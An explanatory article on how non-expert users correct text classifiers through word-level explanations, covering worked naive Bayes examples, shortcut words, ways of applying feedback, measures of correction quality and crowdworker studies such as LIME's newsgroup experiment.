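# Lay users' corrections to text-classifier explanations: their quality and their side effects

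## How a non-expert corrects a text classifier through its explanation

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam and not spam. It learns the categories from examples that people have already sorted. When it makes mistakes, a specialist usually collects more examples or rebuilds the program. Since at least 2009, researchers have been trying another approach, in which the program shows the words that led to its decision and the user points out which words are irrelevant, missing or given too much weight. The user is usually a lay user, someone without training in machine learning, but may know the subject of the texts very well.

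The sports emails are a common test case because nearly anyone can sort them by hand. Suppose Roger writes to a colleague: "Great game tonight. We got the save in the last inning and the bullpen looks fine." The classifier labels the email as hockey, though anyone who follows either sport can see that it is about baseball.

### How five words put an email in the wrong folder

The classifier in this example is a naive Bayes model, one of the simplest kinds. "Naive" refers to its treatment of every word as a separate piece of evidence, as if words in a sentence had nothing to do with one another. It adds the evidence up:

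score = log [P(hockey) / P(baseball)] + sum over words of log [P(word | hockey) / P(word | baseball)]

The classifier predicts hockey if the score is positive and baseball if it is negative. The first term, the log prior odds, compares the number of emails in the two folders the classifier learned from. With 40 hockey emails and 60 baseball emails (all the numbers here are invented), the term is log(40/60), or −0.41, a slight lean towards baseball before the classifier counts any words.

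Each word then shifts the score toward the folder where it occurs more often, by an amount that depends on how much more often it occurs there. Suppose each folder holds about 10,000 words. Roger is a hockey fan who wrote many of the hockey emails, so his name occurs 19 times in that folder and never in the other. A count of zero would let one word cancel all the other evidence, so the classifier adds one to every count, making the counts for Roger's name 20 and 1. The small classifier in this example counts only five of the words in Roger's email, including his name in the sender line.

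| Word | Per 10,000 hockey words | Per 10,000 baseball words | Log ratio | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roger | 20 | 1 | +3.00 | 0.0019 |
| save | 20 | 10 | +0.69 | 0.0010 |
| game | 140 | 100 | +0.34 | 0.0040 |
| tonight | 15 | 12 | +0.22 | 0.0003 |
| inning | 2 | 30 | −2.71 | 0.0028 |

The log ratios and the prior add up to 1.13, which gives odds of about three to one for hockey. Without Roger's name, the score would be about −1.9 and the classifier would label the email as baseball.

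A word-level explanation shows the user the words that most influenced one prediction, sometimes with their weights. Which words those are depends on how the designer measures influence. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, an email program that draws a cloud of words and sizes each one by the ratio of its two probabilities. In the paper's hockey example, "stanley" (as in the Stanley Cup) appears larger than "tiger". For Roger's email, that method would make "roger" the biggest word, followed by "inning" and then "save". *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020), which used the same two sports, instead highlighted the three words with the largest difference between the two probabilities. For Roger's email, those would be "game", "inning" and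 "roger", in that order. "Game" comes first because it is common, although it moved the score by only a third of a point. A user who objected that "game" fits both sports would be right, but the word hardly affects the score.

Naive Bayes predictions are easy to explain because the numbers that explain a prediction are the same ones that produced it. For the many classifiers without such readable parts, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that uses only the classifier's outputs. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum of words to those results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original, and displays the few words with the largest weights. The result is an approximation that holds near that one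 text and, unlike the naive Bayes numbers, can be wrong about the classifier.

### Shortcuts

Roger's name is a shortcut, a word or pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not where people mean to use the classifier. It works as long as the emails come from the same few correspondents, but it fails when Roger writes about baseball and is useless in an office where his name never appears in the emails.

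Real data are full of cues that predict a message's label but have little to do with its topic. Much of the research uses 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for the widely used software library scikit-learn, lists cues that classifiers pick up from it: technical header lines, signs that the sender belongs to a university, and the names and email addresses of people who were posting at the time. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back from training. But it relied partly on the word "Posting", which is part of a header. The word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. When they removed the headers, the classifier relied on the names of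 prolific posters.

The hope in asking lay users for corrections is that they will notice words that look wrong, such as a person's name in a topic classifier. They need no statistics to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. However, a word that looks sensible can still be a shortcut, and an odd-looking one can be harmless.

### Explanation, feedback, update

The standard account of the procedure is *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021). (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.) They define explanation-based human debugging as fixing or mitigating bugs in a trained model using feedback that people give in response to explanations of it. By "bug" they mean any contamination in the learning or the prediction that leads to wrong answers or teaches the model a harmful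 association. Roger's name and mislabelled training emails are both bugs in this sense.

Correcting a classifier through its explanation takes three steps. The system shows an explanation, a person responds, and the developers or an automatic routine use the response to change the model. This loop can run once or repeat, with a new explanation after every change. Designs differ in who picks the texts. In EluciDebug, the user browses the folders and chooses what to correct. In Teso and Kersting's *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, the learning program selects a text and explains its query, and the user answers the query and corrects the explanation.

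What can the user say in return? The older and simpler option is instance-level feedback, which confirms or corrects the label of one text ("this is baseball"). Feature-level feedback is about the words themselves. The user can take a word out, put one in, or change how much one counts, and EluciDebug allows all of these. The 40 people who used the full version for half an hour added 34.5 words on average, removed 8.2 and adjusted the weight of a word 18.3 times. (The program started them off with only ten words, so there was a lot to add.)

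On Roger's email the options have very different effects. The starting score is 1.1.

| The user's correction | What changes in the model | New score | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This email is baseball" | The email joins the baseball training examples | 0.2 | hockey |
| "Ignore *roger*" | The name leaves the word list | −1.9 | baseball |
| "Count *bullpen* too" | A new word joins the list, with 1 hockey and 15 baseball occurrences per 10,000 | −1.6 | baseball |
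| "*Inning* matters more for baseball" | Its probability in baseball emails doubles | 0.4 | hockey |

In the first row, the classifier would still get this email wrong after the user has given it the right label. One more baseball example raises the baseball count of "roger" from 1 to 2, but the name is still ten times as frequent in hockey emails. A label also doesn't explain why it is right. Kulesza and colleagues describe an engineer, Alice, who moves a message about hockey from her colleague Bob into her sports folder and can only hope that the program picks up on the topic and ignores the sender. With feature-level feedback, she can specify the word she means. In *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that a handful of explanations from a person is often as useful as many labels, and that people readily offer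 explanations when given the chance.

### Three ways to apply a correction

The user's remark still has to become a change in the model, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni sort the techniques into three groups.

The most direct is to change the model's parameters, the stored numbers from which it computes its score. EluciDebug does this through the imaginary occurrences described above. Its formula for the probability of a word in a class is

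P(word | class) = (imaginary occurrences + real occurrences of the word) / (the same total for all words)

and when the user drags a word's bar upwards, the number of imaginary occurrences goes up. "Inning" has 29 real occurrences and one imaginary one in the baseball folder. Raise the imaginary ones to 31 and its probability there doubles, from 30 in 10,000 to about 60. There is a catch, which Kulesza and colleagues noticed: as the user labels more emails the real occurrences pile up, and the imaginary ones count for less and less, so that an early correction would slowly fade. Their program therefore recalculates the imaginary occurrences after each new label to keep the proportion the user chose.

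Smith-Renner and colleagues used a blunter rule. Their participants named the three most useful words in an email and the class each word belonged to. For every word named, the researchers raised its weight by 20% for that class and lowered it by 20% for the other. Taking the weight to be the word's probability, the rule for a word that the user assigns to baseball is

new P(word | baseball) = 1.2 × old P(word | baseball)
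new P(word | hockey) = 0.8 × old P(word | hockey)

The ratio between the two shifts by a factor of 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, so each occurrence of the word moves the score by log 1.5, about 0.41, towards baseball. The shift is the same however strong the word was before. If a user names "inning" for baseball, the score of Roger's email falls from 1.13 to 0.73, which is still hockey. If the user names "inning", "save" and "game", it falls to −0.08, just enough to put the email in the right folder. But the rule gives users no way to reject a word, so Roger's name will still add its full 3.00 points towards hockey in his next email about baseball. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni remark that the figure of 20% gave good results, but that it is unclear why, or whether another figure would do better.

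Changing parameters is fast because it requires no retraining, but it only works if a person's remark can be mapped onto the model's parameters. The second approach, changing the training data, works with any model. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted the words their participants had marked, then retrained the classifier on the remaining text. This approach also includes correcting wrong labels and adding altered copies of training texts to weaken the link between a shortcut and its label (for instance, copies of the hockey emails with other names in place of Roger's).

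The third approach leaves the data alone and changes the training objective, the quantity that the training procedure tries to make as small as possible. Normally that quantity measures wrong predictions. The developer adds a penalty for relying on the wrong words:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (importance the model gives to words the user rejected)

The number λ sets how much weight the user's opinion gets relative to the training examples. When λ is zero, the user's opinion has no effect. When λ is very large, the model avoids the rejected words even if this makes some of its predictions on the training data wrong. That is useful if the user was right about those words and only harmful otherwise. As of 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of no study that tested which technique suits which task or model.

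### The people who give the corrections

The imagined user in much of this work is an office worker with too much email. Smith-Renner and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to pretend that they had to sort their boss's email. Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people from a university and the surrounding town, and excluded anyone who had gone beyond an introductory programming course. Of the fifteen studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, seven used participants whom the researchers selected (some of them with machine-learning training), three used crowdworkers, and one did not report its setting. The other four simulated the user with a routine that already had the right answers, which is cheap and quick but leaves out the errors, boredom and annoyance of real people.

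Non-experts are brought in partly because developers often lack the knowledge that the correction requires. A doctor, for example, can judge which words in a medical record should matter, while the people who build the classifier seldom can. Some programs also learn from a single person, so no specialist is available to fix each user's copy. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) gives the examples of desktop organisers and handwriting recognisers, which learn their rules of behaviour from the individual end user. Researchers also use crowdworkers because they can recruit hundreds of them. The quality of crowdworkers' answers varies, so studies add entry requirements, attention checks or several opinions on each question. In-person sessions rarely reach a hundred participants but let researchers watch what people do.

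Text suits these participants better than most data because they understand words before anyone explains the model. But lay people are poor at telling who wrote a passage or whether a product review is fake, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that such tasks are unsuitable for this kind of debugging.

### Updates that never happen

Some researchers ask for corrections and only pretend to use them. Smith-Renner and colleagues studied how explanations and the chance to give feedback affect people's opinion of a classifier. They told participants that their feedback would go into the model once they had reviewed all 20 emails, but they did not update the model. Participants could not discover this because, in the final part of the session, they guessed how the model would label four emails without seeing its predictions. The researchers applied the 20% rule only after the study, to see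 how useful the feedback was.

The pretence separates the effect of giving feedback from the effect of a changed classifier. If the model changed during the session, participants who gave good corrections would soon see a better classifier than those who gave bad ones, and both would see a different classifier from participants who could give no feedback. If the people who gave feedback then reported more trust, the reason could be that they liked having a say or that they had a better classifier. With a frozen model, everyone judges the same predictions, and participants differ only in whether they give feedback.

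However, such a study cannot show how people react when they watch their corrections take effect, or fail to. Kulesza and colleagues took the opposite approach with EluciDebug, which always applies the user's feedback and marks each resulting change on the screen with small arrows. They reasoned that people stop correcting a system that seems to disregard them.

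## What counts as a good correction

In this invented example, a car accessories shop has trained a classifier to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. The classifier's explanation highlights eight words, and a crowdworker deletes the four that look wrong to her.

| Word | Counts towards | Why the shop's reviews link them | Same link in other shops? | Worker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
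| great | positive | It is praise | yes | keep |
| broke | negative | Products fail | yes | keep |
| refund | negative | Customers want their money back | yes | keep |
| fit | negative | Customers mostly mention fit when a part did not fit | yes | delete |
| minutes | positive | "Installed it in five minutes" | yes | delete |
| premium | positive | It is the name of the shop's most popular seat covers | no | keep |
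| kevin | positive | A contented customer signs all his reviews | no | delete |
| imported | positive | The website adds this tag to reviews copied from manufacturers | no | delete |

Three of the eight words ("premium", "kevin" and "imported") are shortcuts. She deleted two of them, along with two useful words. Four measures of correction quality are in common use: precision and recall against known shortcuts, agreement with other people, the change in held-out accuracy, and the change in accuracy on a shifted test set. The same four deletions can score very differently depending on the measure.

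### Precision and recall against known shortcuts

Precision is the share of deleted words that were shortcuts, and recall is the share of the shortcuts on display that the person deleted.

precision = shortcuts deleted / words deleted = 2/4 = 50%
recall = shortcuts deleted / shortcuts shown = 2/3 = 67%

These figures should be compared with guessing. Someone who picked four of the eight words at random would find at least two shortcuts half of the time, so the worker's result is no evidence of skill. Someone who deleted all eight words would have perfect recall. Recall also covers only the shortcuts that the explanation displayed. If the classifier relies on thirty others, the worker had no chance to find them.

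Both measures require an answer key. The most certain way to get one is to plant the shortcut, because researchers then know exactly what it is. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, put two exclamation marks at the end of a quarter of their training examples and gave 90% of those examples the same label. A planted cue may, however, be easier to spot than one that arose by accident.

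Other researchers ask people to write the answer key. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), two annotators marked the most heavily weighted words in sentiment and toxicity classifiers as spurious or genuine. In film reviews, for example, "wonderful" is genuine, but "Spielberg" is spurious because the name is not praise, even though the director's films tend to get good reviews. The annotators agreed on about 96% of the words. But such a key is itself a set of human judgements about which words should matter. If the annotators find "fit" an odd sign of a bad review, they will mark it as spurious, and a worker who deletes it will be scored as correct.

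A third kind of key comes from testing the classifier itself. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) worked mainly on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, "never" is associated with contradiction (an odds ratio of 2.86), but that alone does not prove that a classifier trained on the data uses the word. So they had one language model rewrite examples to remove a suspected cue without changing the meaning, had another check the rewrite, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten suspected cues, the neural network BERT used nine and a close relative, RoBERTa, used six. On sentiment data, the same procedure found no cue that the classifier used, and training it to ignore the suspected ones did not help. An answer key built from word counts alone would therefore have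 included cues that the classifier did not use.

Researchers also disagree about what "spurious" means. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts a view on which every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious with a causal view, on which a correlation is spurious if the word has no direct effect on the label. The word "great" would count as spurious under the first view but not the second. A shop owner would care more about whether the word still predicts the label where the shop uses the classifier, which determines whether the word is a shortcut. Nobody can write the answer key for corrections without knowing where the classifier will be used.

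### Agreement with other people

Agreement is the share of words on which a person makes the same decision as others who saw the same explanation. Suppose ten workers correct the shop's classifier, and most delete "kevin", "imported", "fit" and "minutes" and keep the rest. Our worker then agrees with the majority on all eight words, even though she made the right decision on only five when measured against the shortcuts.

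Most studies of text classifiers ask people to decide which words in an explanation are relevant, according to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni. People can do this without knowing how the words behave in the data. High agreement is still useful because it rules out careless clicking. But it doesn't show that the judgements are correct, since people who share a language also share intuitions about it, including wrong ones. Ribeiro and colleagues took their crowdworkers' agreement on deletions as a sign that the workers were converging on correct models, but they also needed evidence of accuracy.

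### Held-out and shifted accuracy

Each of the other two measures is the corrected classifier's accuracy minus the original's. The change in held-out accuracy is calculated on unseen texts from the same source as the training data, and the change in shifted accuracy on texts from another source, where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

In the invented example, the shifted test set comes from a rival car-accessories shop, where Kevin runs the returns desk and customers call a part "imported" when it took six weeks to arrive. Each shop supplies 1,000 unseen reviews.

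| Reviews classified correctly | Same shop | Rival shop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the corrections | 900 | 740 |
| Effect of deleting "kevin" and "imported" | −40 | +80 |
| Effect of deleting "fit" and "minutes" | −20 | −20 |
| After the corrections | 840 | 800 |

Held-out accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, and shifted accuracy rises from 74% to 80%. The held-out reviews contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so removing the shortcuts removes useful clues. A researcher who looked only at held-out accuracy would conclude that the worker had damaged the classifier, while one who looked only at shifted accuracy would miss her two mistakes, which caused the classifier to mislabel 20 more reviews in each shop.

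This happens with real data too. In *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), crowdworkers switched off suspicious parts of a neural network that separated messages about atheism from those about Christianity. The network's F1 score, which balances precision and recall over the two classes, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on messages from the same collection but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects.

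Wang and Culotta got a similar result within their own data sets. They separated the test sentences in which a spurious word points to the right label from those in which it misleads, such as a scathing review of a Spielberg film. As they removed spurious words, the classifier's sentiment score fell by about 20% where the words had helped. Where the words had misled, it rose by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for Kindle reviews. The combined score fell because the words had helped in more sentences than they had misled. Held-out sets normally have the same imbalance, since a word becomes a shortcut by pointing to the right label most of the time.

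It may also explain why feedback about words has often looked disappointing. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, note that earlier work found no significant gains from such feedback on held-out data. In their own sentiment experiments, the feedback again made little difference on held-out data but clearly improved accuracy on reviews from other sources.

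However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of the user's skill, because it depends on the update technique as well as the feedback. If the program lowers a deleted word's weight only slightly, a correct deletion helps little and a wrong one does little harm. To find out whether lay users are good at spotting shortcuts, a study has to look at the words they chose.

### Plausible and reliable are different things

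Lay users judge a word by whether it looks related to the label, but the classifier should rely on a word only if it still predicts the label where the classifier will be used. A word can meet both criteria, either one alone, or neither, which gives four cases.

| | Reliable | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "great": people keep it and are right | "premium": people keep it and are wrong |
| Implausible | "fit": people delete it and are wrong | "kevin": people delete it and are right |

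Users who judge only by plausibility will get "great" and "kevin" right and the other two wrong, however careful they are. How well lay users do in a study therefore depends heavily on which kinds of words the data contain. The names and header words in 20 Newsgroups are among the least plausible shortcuts, so a good result on that collection is little evidence of how the same people would handle "premium".

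There is some evidence that people do leave plausible shortcuts alone. In another of their experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained a network to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses'. Because most of the surgeons were men and most of the nurses women, the network used gender as a clue. Crowdworkers looked at clouds of phrases that activated each part of the network and said which occupation, if any, the phrases suggested. The instructions told them firmly not to treat gendered words as evidence. The workers removed enough to reduce the network's gender bias, but most of them approved clouds with phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which pair a gendered word with a good clue. One annotator then went through the clouds again and switched off everything that prominently featured a gendered word, and the bias fell further. On a data set of abusive messages, the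 crowdworkers' choices increased the bias. They had a good reason to keep phrases like "these girls are terrible", which are abusive, but such phrases also lead the network to associate girls with abuse.

Some words don't fit neatly into the table. Joshi and colleagues describe them with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word would change a text's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would give it the first text's label. For "Titanic" in a film review, both are about zero, so a classifier can ignore the word without losing useful information. "Not" is often necessary, since removing it from "not good" reverses the meaning, but it is far from sufficient, since many positive reviews contain it. A classifier that labels every review containing "not" as negative is using a shortcut,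 but if the word were deleted, the classifier couldn't tell "not good" from "good".

Joshi and colleagues tested this on pairs of sentences. Erasing information about the planted exclamation marks from a network's internal representation hardly changed its accuracy, but accuracy on the difficult examples dropped sharply when they erased information about how many words the two sentences shared, a misleading but necessary clue. For words that are similarly misleading but necessary, the right correction is to teach the classifier about the context, which a user cannot do by deleting the word.

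### What happens when people reject odd words

Liu, Guo and Mahmud (2021), in *When and Why does a Model Fail?*, asked crowdworkers to check the vocabulary of a sentiment classifier, a neural network trained on about seven million short texts. The researchers picked the 2,000 positive or negative words with the most influence on its predictions. They showed each word to five workers, along with a dictionary definition and the sentiment the network had learned for it, but none of the texts in which it occurred. At least three workers gave the same answer for 1,725 of the words, and they judged that the network had learned the wrong sentiment for 161 of those. For example, it treated "netflix" and "dems" as negative, and the restaurant chains "panera" and "popeyes" as positive.

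(The paper reports 86.25% agreement between assessors, but that is just 1,725 divided by 2,000. It is the share of words with a majority, and says little about how often any two assessors agreed.)

The researchers used the rejected words to predict when the classifier would be wrong. For each text they calculated how much of the support for the predicted label came from rejected words:

error score = total contribution of rejected words / total contribution of words supporting the prediction

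The network labelled "Panera gives me diarrhea" as positive. "Panera" contributed 0.576 to that decision and "gives" contributed 0.046. The score is the contribution of "Panera" divided by the sum of the two, 0.576/0.622, or 0.93, and the system flags the prediction as suspect. On a public test set of tweets, 67.7% of the predictions it flagged at the loosest setting were wrong. At the strictest setting reported, it flagged far fewer predictions, and 85.9% of them were wrong.

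Those numbers are less impressive than they look, because the classifier was right only 46.3% of the time and flagging tweets at random would have succeeded about 54% of the time. The crowd's rejections did help identify the classifier's mistakes, and among the 100 most suspect predictions they did better than the classifier's own uncertainty (82% against 71%). But Liu and colleagues did not retrain the classifier without the rejected words or look for shortcuts among the words that the assessors had approved. Some of the 161 may have been like "fit". If people mostly tweet about Netflix when it stops working, its name is a useful sign of a complaint, but an assessor would not learn that from a dictionary definition.

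### Three hundred people and the word "fit"

In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied words that look wrong but help predict the right label. They trained logistic regression classifiers on Amazon reviews in five product categories, with 200,000 reviews per category. Much like naive Bayes, logistic regression adds up a weight for every word. All the classifiers reached an F1 of at least 0.90 on unseen reviews.

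To find the odd words, the researchers took the 200 most positive and 200 most negative words in each category and used a language model, BART, to predict which sentiment each word would convey in such reviews. BART had no training on the task, so its predictions reflected only the word's general associations. A word was a candidate if BART was at least 80% confident that it was negative but the classifier gave it a large positive weight, or if BART made no clear prediction. The researchers kept only the candidates whose removal made the classifier significantly worse. To check BART's predictions, they had participants judge 600 words by intuition, with five people judging each word, and the answers correlated with BART's at 0.91.

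The words they found make sense in context. "Problems" indicates a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems". "Fit" is negative in reviews of car products because customers expect parts to fit and mention it when they don't. "Minutes" is positive for car products, which people install in minutes, and negative for pet products, which pets destroy in minutes.

The 300 participants were crowdworkers on the platform Prolific, divided into six groups of 50. Each of them judged four odd words. They moved a slider towards positive or negative, listed situations in which a reviewer might use the word that way, and said whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. One group had no help. The others had one or two of these tools:

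- a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word;
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing it;
- typical phrases for each sentiment, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes".

Without help, participants chose the right sentiment 50% of the time, no better than chance. Even when they chose correctly, they would have had the classifier ignore the word half the time, so they both chose the right sentiment and said the classifier should use the word in only 25% of cases.

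The pie chart improved both figures, but people who had only the chart were no better at explaining why the word worked, and they did not find the chart more helpful or trustworthy than having no tool. The sample reviews alone took longer to read and did not help people choose the right sentiment. The typical phrases helped people choose the right sentiment and explain why the word worked. Combining the chart with either reviews or phrases gave the best results. None of the tools made participants more confident.

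Participants had to guess the sentiment, whereas a person correcting a classifier sees what it has learned and can try to work out why. The 25% therefore doesn't show how often lay users would keep such words in a debugging session. The larger problem is that the system should have used every word in this part of the study, so a tool that made people accept anything would have scored perfectly.

The pie chart may be close to such a tool. For "Posting", the header word in the atheism messages, it would show what looks like overwhelming evidence. A chart of the training data cannot distinguish "fit" from "kevin", because both predict the label there. The typical phrases are more likely to help people tell them apart. "Does not fit" is a reason that would hold in any shop, and a list of reviews signed by Kevin shows that the word is only a signature. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone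 may lead people to accept a word without understanding it, but they did not test the tools on shortcuts.

They also tested their classifiers only on reviews from the same product category. "Minutes" is therefore reliable for car products, but it would become a shortcut if the shop used the same classifier for dog toys. A user who deleted it because the shop was planning that change would be making a good correction.

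### Is deleting "fit" a mistake?

If the worker deletes "fit" because she thinks it has nothing to do with bad reviews, she is mistaken about a fact, and the right phrases might change her mind. But a person can know that a word predicts the label and still not want the classifier to use it. Wang and Culotta give the example of names of ethnic groups, which occur in many toxic comments because those groups are often the targets of abuse. A moderator may well want a toxic-comment classifier to ignore the names, even if it then catches fewer toxic comments, because otherwise it will flag harmless comments by or about members of those groups. When Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had an annotator remove everything involving gendered words from their abuse classifier, its F1 fell by 4%. The correction made the classifier less biased, as intended, so the lower F1 should not count against the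 annotator.

A word's looking odd is not by itself a good reason to delete it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that once people know how a model makes decisions, they usually rely on intuition to judge whether it should make them that way. They consider this unsatisfactory because people often value machine learning for finding relationships that defy intuition. On that argument, a user who thinks a word looks wrong should find out where the link between the word and the label comes from before deciding whether to delete it.

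Whether a correction is good also depends on whose classifier it is. Someone who corrects her own email program has to live with its errors, so she may reasonably prefer one she can follow to one that is slightly more accurate. A crowdworker paid to improve a shop's classifier doesn't have that reason, and her deletion of "fit" is an error if the shop wants accuracy. But the instructions may be at fault. If she was told to delete irrelevant words, she did the task she was given, and a researcher who later scores her against a list of shortcuts is judging her on a different one. A study could check this by showing her the phrases that contain the word and asking whether she still wants to delete it, and why.

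## Whether crowdworkers find the real shortcuts

The best-known evidence that lay users can remove shortcuts from a text classifier comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowdworkers the words that influenced a classifier's predictions and asked which ones to leave out of the next round of training. The workers knew the basics of religion, the subject of the texts, but had no expertise in machine learning. They could judge a word only by its meaning, since they did not know what texts the researchers would use to test the retrained classifier.

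### Three rounds of deletions

The classifier told atheist from Christian newsgroup messages partly by header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". To test it on other texts, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. It classified 94.0% of unseen newsgroup messages correctly but only 57.3% of the web pages, where guessing would have got 50%. The researchers also made a second version by manually removing many of the words that do not carry over to other texts. That version did worse on the newsgroup messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

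The workers started from the uncleaned classifier. Each looked at ten messages, with the ten most influential words highlighted in each and a bar chart of how strongly each word counted towards Christianity or atheism. They marked the words to delete, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier for each worker without those words. New workers reviewed these classifiers in the next round.

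| Round | Classifiers at the start | Workers for each | Classifiers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 250 |

That makes 310 turns at marking words, though the paper counts classifiers, so it is unclear whether anyone took more than one turn. A turn lasted 3.6 minutes on average, so all three rounds took just under eleven minutes of human work per classifier.

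Accuracy on the web pages rose. The paper charts it round by round but doesn't give the values. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey describes the classifier as generalising better after every round. The different lines of classifiers also became closer in accuracy over the rounds.

### Choosing the ten messages

Ribeiro and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which messages the workers saw. One was to pick them at random. The other, which they call submodular pick, tries to cover as many of the classifier's important words as possible in a few messages. It first gives every word an importance:

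importance of a word = √(sum of the sizes of its weights in all the explanations)

The program then picks messages one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet shown. Suppose the words have these invented importances: 15 for "posting", 12 for "host", 10 for "god", 6 for "church" and 5 for the name of a frequent poster. One message is explained by "posting" and "host", a second by "posting" and "god", and a third by "god", "church" and the name. The program picks the first message, whose words add up to 27. The second would now add only the 10 for "god", so the program picks the third next, which adds 21. A random choice might have shown the worker "posting" twice and never the name.

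The classifiers did better on the web pages when the program chose the messages than when the messages were random. Workers also deleted more words when the program chose, averaging 200 on each path through the three rounds, against 157 with random messages. This is probably because they saw more distinct words, since a worker who sees the same header word in six of ten messages can delete it only once.

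### Nobody counted the shortcuts

The experiment has no answer key for the deleted words, and the paper does not report how many of the 200 were shortcuts or how many shortcuts the workers saw and left in. It therefore gives neither the workers' recall (hit rate) nor their false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate words they deleted by mistake.

The number of deletions is a reason to want both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Each round showed at most 100 words, ten in each of ten messages. If a path means one worker's turn in each of the three rounds, its workers saw no more than 300 different words and deleted at least two-thirds of them. Deleting two-thirds of the words at random would give an expected hit rate and false-alarm rate of 67% each. If only 100 of the 300 words were shortcuts, even workers who found every one must have also deleted at least 100 sound words.

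The rise in accuracy shows that the deletions helped on balance, but not how selective they were. A classifier for religious texts has many relevant words that carry similar information ("god", "church", "bible"), so it can probably lose a good number of them without much harm, while removing a few header words could help a lot. The experiment compared only the two ways of choosing messages. A comparison group with the same number of random deletions would have shown how much of the gain depended on the workers' judgement.

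In another part of the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated the users and did know which features were untrustworthy, because they had added ten artificial ones to product reviews. In training, each artificial feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, but in the test reviews it was equally common in both. The simulation assumed that users would mark every artificial feature on display as untrustworthy and nothing else, so its good results don't show whether real people can tell such features from genuine ones.

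### Shortcuts that a few lines of code could remove

A more basic objection is that the shortcuts were too obvious. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey credits this objection to a 2020 tutorial by Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh, who remarked that the flaws in such experiments are often obvious artefacts. A developer could remove them by stripping punctuation and blanking out names before training. For the newsgroup messages, deleting headers and names would remove the cues that Ribeiro and colleagues describe. Five of the fifteen studies in the survey used this collection of messages.

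The objection rightly limits what the experiment can prove about plausible shortcuts, such as the shop's "premium", but it is a less convincing reason to do without the workers. A developer has to know that a problem exists before writing code to remove it, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that the problems in this collection are hard to see from the messages and predictions alone. The workers improved the classifier without being told about headers.

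Easy shortcuts are also common ones, and a person has to see a shortcut before deleting it. With "Posting" in 22% of the training messages, the chance that at least one of ten messages picked at random contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.22)¹⁰ = 92%

For a shortcut that occurs in 1% of messages, the same calculation gives a chance of less than 10%. The worker would have to read 230 messages for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once, which would take almost an hour and a half at the pace of this experiment. Submodular pick would not help much either, because a word's importance depends on how many explanations it appears in. If two words have equal weight but one appears in 220 messages and the other in 10, the more common word gets nearly five times the importance.

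Research on automatic detection has a similar weakness. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) argues that earlier tests, some of which inserted first names, pronouns or adjectives into film reviews, covered only extreme shortcuts. It introduces a data set with milder ones. It also notes that methods of scoring words often give conflicting results for the same prediction, so a lay user's chance to reject a shortcut may depend on which method the developer chose.

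### Telling a weak classifier from a better one

In an easier task before the deletion experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowdworkers explanations from the uncleaned and hand-cleaned classifiers side by side and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations covered six messages, and each explanation listed six words. They tested each combination of explanation method and way of choosing messages with 100 people. People did well with every combination, and best with LIME and submodular pick.

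The result was very different when there were no header words to reveal which classifier was weaker. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) trained two neural networks to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. One trained for eight passes over the data, until it stopped improving, and reached an F1 of 0.90. The other trained for one pass and reached 0.81. Crowdworkers saw a review that both networks had given the same label, with three words or phrases highlighted for each network, and chose the network that seemed more reasonable. Right answers scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unsure, wrong answers lost the same amounts, and "no preference" scored 0.

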